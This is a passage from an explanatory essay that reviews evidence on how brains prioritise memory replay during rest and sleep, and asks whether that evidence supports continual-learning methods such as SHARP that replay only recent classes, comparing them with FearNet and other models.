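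During ripples in pauses on the maze, the mice mostly replayed the current trial. In later sleep, they replayed some trials much more than others, largely the ones they had replayed most while awake. The distributions of awake and sleep replay across trials had a correlation of 0.86, in 16 sessions from five mice. Sleep before the maze showed no such relationship. Sleep Review reports that the mice replayed events more in sleep if five to twenty ripples had immediately followed them.

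All the trials took place on the same maze with the same reward, so novelty of place and size of reward can't explain why some trials were replayed more than others. If recency alone determined replay, the last trials would have been replayed most. The researchers did not include a trial's position in the session among the predictors they compared, so recency could still have had a weaker effect.

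The 2025 review *Awake replay* concludes that awake replay may prioritize memories by tagging them before sleep. The evidence from both experiments is correlational, so something else about a trial, such as the animal's attention, could make the hippocampus replay it both when the animal is awake and when it sleeps.

### Fifteen satellites

The best evidence on what people replay comes from *Human hippocampal replay during rest prioritizes weakly learned information* (Schapiro, McDevitt and colleagues, 2018). Twenty-four people learned the parts and names of 15 invented satellites from three families. Training ended once they had answered about two-thirds of a block of questions correctly. They took a memory test and then viewed each satellite 32 times in an MRI scanner, which gave the researchers a pattern of hippocampal activity for each one.

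Next, the participants rested in the scanner. The researchers compared their hippocampal activity at each moment with the 15 patterns and counted strong matches as possible replays. For each person, they correlated the amount of replay of each satellite with that person's test score for it.

The average correlation was −0.145, so people replayed the satellites they had remembered worst slightly more than the others. Twelve hours later, the participants came back, rested in the scanner and took a second test. The correlation was now positive, at 0.112, so they did better on the satellites they had just replayed more.

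Half of the participants had slept between the sessions and half had stayed awake. More replay of a satellite was associated with greater improvement between the two tests, but only in participants who had slept. The average correlation was 0.093 for them and −0.066 for those who had stayed awake.

These correlations are small, and each is based on 15 objects per person, but the first two were statistically reliable. When Schapiro and colleagues swapped the labels of satellites within a family, the link with memory disappeared, so the matches seem to reflect individual objects. They also found no sign in the brain's attention network that people had simply paid more attention to the difficult satellites in the scanner.

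Extra exposure might also have led to extra replay, and this explanation is harder to exclude. During training, anyone who made a mistake had to repeat the question until they got it right, so the poorly remembered satellites had probably come up more often. Each satellite was shown 32 times in the scanner, which reduces this difference but doesn't remove it.

The finding seems to conflict with the first half of the rat experiment, in which more laps led to more replay. Schapiro and colleagues suggest that replay may first rise and then fall as a memory grows stronger, because the hippocampus may have nothing to replay when something has barely been learned. If so, a track that a rat has run only once would get little replay, and more laps would increase it. By the rats' second visit to a track, or after about half an hour or more of training on the satellites, further learning would reduce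 replay. No single experiment has yet followed a memory through both the rise and the fall.

The participants learned all 15 satellites in the same session, so the results show how replay varies with memory strength only among recent memories. They don't show whether people would replay a weak memory from last year before a strong one from this morning.

### Older and newer memories in the same sleep

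*Sleep microstructure organizes memory replay* (2025), a study in *Nature*, looked at older and newer memories together. It combined recordings from many hippocampal cells with measurements of pupil size in naturally sleeping mice. During non-REM sleep, when most ripples occur, the pupils alternately shrank and widened. This happened on a time scale of about a minute, according to a passage from the paper quoted by Refractor.

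Ripples mostly replayed recent experience when the mice's pupils were small, and replay of earlier memories was more common when their pupils were wide. The mice replayed both during the same sleep, but largely at different moments. The researchers tested this against the idea that the brain mixes old and new memories at random, and they suggest that separating the two protects fragile new memories from interference.

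They then disrupted ripples in each state separately. Disrupting them while the mice's pupils were small impaired recall of recent memories, but disrupting them while the pupils were wide had no effect on behaviour. Replay of recent events thus seems to matter more for recall in the short term. Replay of older memories may still have a function, because a memory that is already stable might survive the loss of a little replay without any visible change.

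The study also casts doubt on earlier estimates, because an experiment that averages over a whole period of sleep, or samples one state more than the other, could find a different balance between recent and older memories.

Replay may be linked to small pupils in people as well. Dash, Claudino and colleagues (2026), in *Constricted pupil states index neural replay during wakeful rest in humans*, recorded the brain's magnetic fields in 25 people as they learned a sequence of movements, with short rests between practice periods. Replay of the sequence was more common when the pupils were small. The participants learned only one new sequence, so the experiment couldn't show whether people replay older memories when their pupils are wide.

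*Offline ensemble co-reactivation links memories across days* found that groups of neurons that had been active during experiences on different days became active again at the same time, and that this helped link the two memories. This happened mostly while the animals were awake. A new event can apparently bring an older one back into replay, so a memory's age alone doesn't determine how likely it is to be replayed.

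### Can researchers separate the influences?

Five influences on replay have reasonable support, but most experiments changed more than one of them at a time.

| Influence | Effect on replay or reactivation | What usually varied with it |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | More for new places than for familiar ones | Strength of the memory, and often recency |
| Amount of experience | More in sleep after more laps on a new track | Time on the track, pauses and rewards |
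| Weakness | More at rest for objects that people remembered badly | Extra practice on difficult objects |
| Reward | More ripples after rewarded turns | Whether the animal had chosen correctly |
| Recency | Fades over hours, and favours later rooms | Sleep and other experiences in between |

Novelty and recency are especially hard to separate because a place is new only on the first visit. In work that Ólafsdóttir and colleagues review, pairs of cells reactivated most strongly on the first day in a new environment and less on later days. Each day's visit was equally recent when the animals next rested, so the decline has to do with growing familiarity. The five-room experiment supports a similar conclusion for ripples in CA3.

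Reward is tied to the amount of experience in much of this work. The rats in Huelin Gorriz and colleagues' experiment received chocolate-flavoured milk at the end of every run, so they got more milk on tracks where they ran more laps. They may also have come to value the milk differently as they became less hungry or found the track less interesting.

Weakness and novelty may partly be the same thing. A rat that has spent little time on a track has a less stable map of it. In the two-track experiment, the more a track's map had changed between the two visits, the more the rat replayed that track while awake during the second visit. Guskjolen and Cembrowski (2023) conclude in *Engram neurons* that replay often goes to the memories most at risk of degrading. Recent memories are often among these, since they have had little time to stabilise. A brain that replayed fragile memories more would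 therefore appear to favour recent ones, even if their age had no direct effect.

To separate the effects of age and fragility, an experiment would need to compare replay of a strong recent memory with replay of a weak old one, mapping both in the same cells. The track and room experiments mapped only places that the animals had visited that day. Apart from earlier visits to familiar rooms, the experiences were at most a few hours old, so the experiments don't measure how replay is divided between this week's events and last month's.

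## Does the comparison with the brain support replaying only recent classes?

The comparison gives only weak support. When brains favour recent events in replay, they also have other ways of keeping old knowledge. The leading theory of how brains keep that knowledge requires the cortex to learn new material mixed with old. The comparison fits SHARP's frozen units better than its replay policy. It also suggests a different design, in which a network stores examples of only recent classes but still replays every class.

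### From limited replay to limited storage

Gurbuz and colleagues draw the comparison while discussing their experiment with different windows. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Survival depends on efficient computation, so the brain can't revisit all its past experiences.
2. It therefore gives priority to recent events.
3. A network that can't store many examples of every class faces a similar trade-off.
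4. It should therefore give priority to recent classes.

The brain plausibly can't replay everything, since Hayes and colleagues point out that sleep is too short to replay even all the memories related to recent experience. But they treat the choice of what to replay as an open question, and list replay of both new and old memories as a feature of the brain that helps prevent forgetting. Recency is only one of several influences on what rodents and people replay, so the claim about recent events is partly true at best.

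Another problem with applying the biological argument to networks is that the brain has limited time and energy for replay, while SHARP has a limited number of slots. A limit on replay doesn't require discarding anything. An animal that could replay 50 memories a night could get through 1,000 in 20 nights. A network with plenty of disk space but little training time could rotate through its stored classes in the same way. A network with 50 slots can't, because the classes it has deleted are no longer there to replay. The biological argument therefore suits a network short of computation better than one short of storage.

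Overfitting plays no part in the biological argument either, since Gurbuz and colleagues cite no evidence that brains favour recent events to avoid it.

### Events and classes

An event is a particular experience, such as one run along a track, while a class is a category that covers many examples, such as the letter A in anyone's handwriting. Recent events usually involve old categories, so someone who recalls this morning's walk also rehearses what dogs, trees and buses look like. But when SHARP replays 2s and 3s, it doesn't rehearse 0s.

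Memory for events and knowledge of categories may also depend on different parts of the brain. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) reviews studies of people with damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas. These people have great difficulty remembering new events, but they can still learn what a set of items has in common. After studying items based on a single prototype, they judge whether a new item belongs to the same set as well as people without the damage do.

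Learning to recognise handwritten digits is more like that second ability than like remembering a run along a track. Replay may still help with categories. *A neural network account of memory replay and knowledge consolidation* (Barry and Love, 2022) cites several studies in which sleep helped infants and adults apply what they had learned about categories to new examples. But most of the evidence on recency comes from place cells, which show animals replaying paths rather than categories.

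### A fast learner and a slow one

The 1995 paper by McClelland and colleagues set out complementary learning systems theory, which has inspired many replay methods. According to the theory, the hippocampus stores a new experience quickly. It then reactivates the memory many times, and each reactivation slightly changes connections in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. These small changes add up to a lasting memory that no longer depends on the hippocampus. This process is called consolidation.

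A simple formula shows why it takes so many repetitions. If each reactivation closes a fraction *ε* of the gap between the cortex's current response and the right one, then after *N* reactivations the cortex has learned

1 − (1 − *ε*)^*N*

of the memory. With *ε* = 0.01, it has learned 63% after 100 reactivations and 95% after 300. If the hippocampal memory fades after 50, the cortex is left with only 39%. A new memory therefore needs a good deal of replay while the hippocampus still holds it, which is a real reason to favour recent events.

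The main evidence is that damage to the hippocampus harms recent memories more than old ones. In some severe human cases, the loss extends back 15 years or more. In monkeys, surgery impaired memories acquired two or four weeks earlier but not older ones. Rats that lost the hippocampus within a day of an experience later performed at chance, while rats that had the same surgery after a longer delay did much better.

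In rats, a longer delay before surgery improved memory afterwards, which suggests that the memory outside the hippocampus grows stronger during the delay. If the brain simply made one short-lived copy and one long-lived copy of each experience, a longer delay would never improve memory after surgery.

The slow pace also helps to find the structure that many items share. Artificial networks can discover this structure if they learn gradually and keep switching between items, but training on new items alone overwrites the old ones. McClelland and colleagues proposed that the cortex has the same weakness, and that the hippocampus compensates by holding new memories while the cortex learns them interleaved with others. A cortex that trained only on the latest memories would risk the forgetting that the theory was meant to explain.

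### Old material from everyday life

The theory allows some of the old material to come from daily life instead of replay. McClelland and Goddard (1996) write in *Considerations Arising From a Complementary Learning Systems Perspective on Hippocampus and Neocortex* that the hippocampus replays new episodes to the cortex "interleaved with ongoing experience". Someone who has just learned to recognise a kingfisher still gets practice at recognising sparrows and pigeons by seeing them, so the hippocampus could replay mainly the kingfisher.

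Classes never return in standard benchmarks, so models don't get this practice. A model that copies the brain's supposed preference for recent events therefore lacks the experience that makes the preference safe. SHARP generally did better in tests with returning classes, which are closer to an animal's situation.

Ongoing experience can't fully explain how old memories survive, since people can recognise things they haven't seen for years. Researchers have suggested several other possible explanations.

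### Replaying only the old items at risk

The brain may need to replay only the old memories that new learning could disrupt. McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen (2020) explored this idea in *Integration of new information in memory*, starting from experiments by Tse and colleagues in which rats learned where to find different flavours of food.

The rats spent several weeks learning six pairs of flavours and places in one arena. They then learned two new pairs in a single session, each at a location next to a familiar one. Within 48 hours, the researchers removed the hippocampus from half of the rats. These rats later remembered the new pairs as well as the others did. In an unfamiliar arena, however, even rats with an intact hippocampus learned six new pairs only gradually, and those without one made no progress. Information that fits what an animal already knows can apparently reach the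 cortex within two days.

To explain this, McClelland and colleagues used simple networks that learn facts about living things. One network knew two birds, two fish, two trees and two flowers. Its knowledge forms a hierarchy, which splits first into plants and animals, then animals into birds and fish, and so on. A new fish with the same properties as a salmon fits an existing place in this hierarchy, but a penguin doesn't, because it is a bird that swims and can't fly.

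Their analysis divides each new item into two parts. The network can quickly learn the part that matches existing branches, without rehearsing old items. It must learn the part that needs a new branch gradually, interleaved with old items. If the new item overlaps with only one branch, the network can rehearse mostly the items on that branch. For example, to learn a new kind of bird, it might need to replay only the two known birds instead of all eight items. The researchers call this similarity-weighted interleaved learning.

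The principle reduces the amount of replay, but it selects old items by similarity, not age. Suppose the 26 letters arrive in alphabetical order, two per episode. O arrives in the eighth episode and looks more like C and D, from the second, than like M and N, from the seventh. A rule based on similarity would therefore favour C and D, but a window of one episode replays M and N.

Hayes and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment on artificial networks that supports the general idea. Before each update, the method replayed the stored examples on which the update would harm performance the most. This worked better than replaying examples at random. However, any such rule requires some record of the old classes to identify the ones at risk.

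### A different stage of sleep

The brain might also process old memories at another time, during rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, when most vivid dreams occur. Sleep alternates between non-REM and REM stages, with non-REM sleep dominating early in the night and REM sleep becoming more common later. According to Hayes and colleagues, the evidence links non-REM sleep mainly with storing recent experiences, and REM sleep with organising existing knowledge and preventing memories from interfering with each other.

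The evidence on replay during REM sleep is less consistent. An early study found no sign of waking patterns in REM sleep, but a later one found hippocampal place cells replaying them. Hayes and colleagues consider the origin and purpose of REM replay an open question. They also note that the cortex can replay old patterns without the hippocampus, which matters for some motor skills. Recordings from the hippocampus alone could therefore miss some of the brain's replay of old patterns.

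Gurbuz and colleagues acknowledge that SHARP has no equivalent of REM sleep. They compare its replay with non-REM and waking replay. They propose adding a module that would learn from the entries in the long-term memory and keep adjusting how the network measures the distance between representations.

Such a module could learn to separate classes that never share a training batch, like 0s and 6s. But it would then train on stored representations of every past class, so making SHARP more like the brain in this way would mean giving up its restriction to recent classes.

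### Connections that last

The brain can also protect a memory by keeping the connections behind it stable. Many connections between neurons end on tiny protrusions called dendritic spines. Gurbuz and colleagues cite experiments in which some spines grew larger as mice learned a skill and stayed large while the mice learned other skills. When researchers removed the enlarged spines, the mice lost the skill.

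This is a good parallel for SHARP's frozen units. In both cases, learning something changes certain connections, which then persist through later learning.

The parallel is limited because SHARP permanently freezes every connection into a unit, including weak ones that contribute little, while the brain may be more flexible. Hayes and colleagues describe simulations suggesting that sleep can move an old memory onto different neurons and connections, so that competing memories can share a population of neurons. If so, the brain can preserve a memory without keeping every connection the same.

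If stable connections protect old memories, the brain has less need to replay them. This is the strongest version of the biological case for SHARP, but it supports replaying only recent classes when some weights are frozen, not in a network whose weights can all change.

### Competition for fifty replays a night

Howard, Skorheim and Pilly (2022), in *A model of bi-directional interactions between complementary learning systems for memory consolidation*, simulated a hippocampus and a cortex that could each start replay in the other. Connections in the hippocampus learned ten times as fast as those in the cortex, but they faded in about ten days, while those in the cortex took about two years to fade.

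The model learned sequences of items, such as A-B-C-D-E. Each night it had 50 chances to replay something. It picked a starting item at random, with the odds in proportion to a quantity called salience, *s*, which changed according to

d*s*/d*t* = −*s*/*τ* + *λa*.

Here *a* is the item's activity and *τ* is one day. The parameter *λ* is positive during the model's waking phase and zero during its sleep phase, so practice raises an item's salience but replay doesn't. Without practice, salience falls to 37% of its value after one day and 5% after three days.

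Howard and colleagues trained the model on two sequences on the first day, then had it practise only one of them on the next three days. The practised sequence soon made up almost all of the replay. The last column gives a rough prediction from the salience rule alone, assuming that each day of practice adds the same amount.

| Night | Share of replay for the practised sequence | Predicted share |
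|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | 79% |
| 3 | 94% | 92% |
| 4 | 98% | 97% |

On the second night, for example, the practised sequence has a salience of 1 + 0.37 and the other has 0.37, so the practised sequence's share is 79%. The differences between the two columns are no larger than chance would produce with 50 draws a night.

In a second run of the experiment, the neglected sequence's cortical connections grew on the first night but hardly at all after that, and from the third day the model couldn't recall the sequence. When the model learned only one sequence, replay continued every night and the cortical connections became much stronger.

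The simulation shows how a strong preference for recent, well-practised material can crowd out a memory before the cortex has absorbed it. It doesn't show that brains have this preference, because the researchers built it into the salience rule. The favoured sequence also had four times as much practice in total, so its advantage wasn't due to recency alone.

Howard and colleagues give a reason for replaying newer memories more often. If old and new memories were replayed equally often, a new one would have fewer chances to reach the cortex before it faded from the hippocampus. SHARP's replay has a roughly similar role, since it protects units in the later layers for one more episode before they freeze.

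But the model's cortex has a separate neuron for each item, so, unlike in an ordinary network, learning F-G-H-I-J changes none of the connections for A-B-C-D-E. When the researchers used two sequences with a shared item, A-B-C-D-E and F-G-C-I-J, the model stored both but linked C to both D and I, and couldn't use the earlier items to choose between them. It kept both memories intact without learning to tell them apart, as SHARP did with 0s and 6s.

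### Letting a model choose what to replay

Barry and Love let their model learn which categories to replay. They started with a large image network that could already classify 1,000 categories and trained it on ten new ones, with 1,170 images of each. Training lasted 30 simulated days, with replay every night. They repeated this with ten sets of categories.

At night, a small second network, standing in for the hippocampus, chose which category to replay next. It received a reward whenever replay improved the main network's classification. It learned to choose weak categories more often, and a category's initial weakness accounted for 24% of the variation in how often it was replayed. The weak categories improved, but accuracy fell on those the main network had learned well. Overall accuracy was no better than with equal replay of all ten categories.

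This model could explain why people might replay weakly learned material, but it provides little evidence about recency. All ten categories appeared every day, so none was older than the others, and the network had no old categories among the ten to protect from new ones.

A related result is more favourable to SHARP. Replaying all categories equally gave significantly higher accuracy than no replay only on days 2 to 6 and day 8. If replay helps mainly while a category is new, it makes sense to concentrate replay on new categories. But real images of every category kept arriving throughout the 30 days, and this continued training could be why replay stopped helping.

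### Keeping only what recurs

A brain may not need to keep everything it learns. In *Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity*, Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar (2024) propose that long-term memory should store only what short-term memory already recognises, so that one-off events are filtered out.

They represent a memory as a list of changes to connections, *w*\*, and the current short-term connections as *w*. The strength of recall is the dot product

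*r* = *w* · *w*\*.

Long-term memory changes only if *r* reaches a threshold. When the task is to predict labels, this roughly means that long-term memory learns from an example only if short-term memory already predicts the example's label well.

Suppose that 25 of every 100 experiences repeat a reliable pattern and the other 75 are random. If the threshold lets through half of the reliable ones and 2% of the random ones, long-term memory receives 12.5 reliable experiences and 1.5 random ones. It then learns from 89% reliable experiences instead of 25%. The threshold also blocks half of the repetitions, but this does little harm if the pattern keeps coming back.

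In the researchers' simulations, this filter greatly improved long-term memory for reliable patterns. The benefit was larger when a pattern recurred more often, and larger still when its repetitions came in bursts separated by long gaps.

Class-incremental benchmarks are a poor match for this model, because each class arrives in a single burst. Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar also consider an environment in which unreliable patterns repeat several times within a short period. The best filter in that environment favours patterns that return after a moderate delay. It would treat every benchmark class as unreliable and keep it out of long-term memory, so it could fail the benchmark completely even though it suits an animal's environment.

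### A recent-only store that replays everything

*FearNet* (Kemker and Kanan, 2017) separates what a network stores from what it replays. It is based on complementary learning systems theory and has one module for recent memories and another for older ones. Both modules receive features from a fixed, pretrained network.

The recent module, modelled on the hippocampus, stores training examples of the latest classes and classifies a new input by its distance from them. The long-term module, modelled on part of the prefrontal cortex, is a neural network that classifies inputs and can also compress them into short codes and reconstruct them from those codes. For each class, FearNet keeps the average code and a covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the code vary together. A third network estimates which of the two modules holds the class of a given input.

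FearNet first learns half of the classes together, then adds the rest one at a time. After every ten new classes, it goes through a "sleep" phase:

1. For each class in the long-term module, it draws random codes from a normal distribution with that class's average and covariance.
2. The long-term module turns these codes into generated examples. Each old class gets as many as the recent classes have on average.
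3. FearNet mixes the generated examples with the real ones from the recent module and trains the long-term module on both.
4. It empties the recent module.

Although the store contains only recent classes, replay covers every class equally. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. If the recent module keeps them all, the first sleep combines 5,000 real examples of ten recent classes with 25,000 generated examples of 50 older ones. By the fifth sleep, there are 45,000 generated examples of 90 older classes, so old classes make up 90% of the training material.

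Kemker and Kanan scored each method by its accuracy on all the classes seen so far, averaged over the sequence and divided by the accuracy of joint training. On CIFAR-100, FearNet scored 0.947 and iCaRL 0.749. On recordings of 100 kinds of sound, they scored 0.932 and 0.733, and on 200 bird species, 0.891 and 0.864. These scores overstate how close both methods come to joint training, because the early tests cover fewer classes than the joint network had to learn.

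One variation of FearNet shows how much its memory of old classes depends on good replay. In this variation, the covariance matrices recorded only how much each number in the code varied, not how the numbers varied together, so the generated examples matched the real classes less well. On CIFAR-100, the score for the first 50 classes fell from 0.942 to 0.781, while accuracy on the newest class rose from 80.5% to 87.7%.

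FearNet's memory and training time both grow as it learns more classes. It stores a full covariance matrix for each class, which on CIFAR-100 takes up about 69 kilobytes, as much as eight stored examples at four bytes per number. FearNet still needed less memory than iCaRL in this comparison, at 10.7 megabytes against 17.6. Each sleep takes longer than the last because there are more old classes to replay, so under a fixed limit on training time, FearNet could eventually replay only some of them.

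More frequent sleep isn't always better either. On the bird photographs, FearNet retained its earliest classes better when it slept less often, because each sleep disturbed the long-term module a little. But it was worse at recognising new classes, which had to stay in the recent module for longer.

Keeping two stores protects old knowledge from new learning, but the system has to choose between their answers, and FearNet sometimes chose the wrong one. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy on the newest class would have been 91.2% instead of 82.4% if it had always used the right module.

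FearNet matches complementary learning systems theory more closely than SHARP does, at least in how it handles old classes. Its recent module empties after sleep, as some researchers believe the hippocampus does, and its long-term module learns new classes interleaved with old ones. According to Hayes and colleagues, it is still unknown whether the brain erases a memory from the hippocampus after consolidation.

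### Inspiration and evidence

The brain can be a good source of ideas for continual learning without being evidence that a particular method works. Gurbuz and colleagues drew on neuroscience when they chose to replay activations, use sparse connections and freeze some of those connections. These techniques are useful to the extent that they improve a network's performance, even if the biological parallel is poor.

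Making replay more like the brain's also doesn't reliably improve performance. Brains don't sample their memories uniformly, but Hayes and colleagues report that in several large image-classification studies, uniform random replay does almost as well as more complicated selection and takes less computation. Selective replay has brought clearer gains in reinforcement learning.

People keep knowledge for decades and can't replay all of it every night, so a learning system can retain old knowledge without constantly rehearsing everything. This counts against the idea that every method must replay every class in every episode. But people may also rely on stable connections, repeated experience and occasional replay of older memories, so their success doesn't show that replaying recent material is enough.

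Hayes and colleagues suggest that researchers could also use artificial networks to learn about the brain. They can test many replay rules in the networks, see which ones preserve old knowledge most efficiently, and then look for signs of those rules in recordings from sleeping animals.
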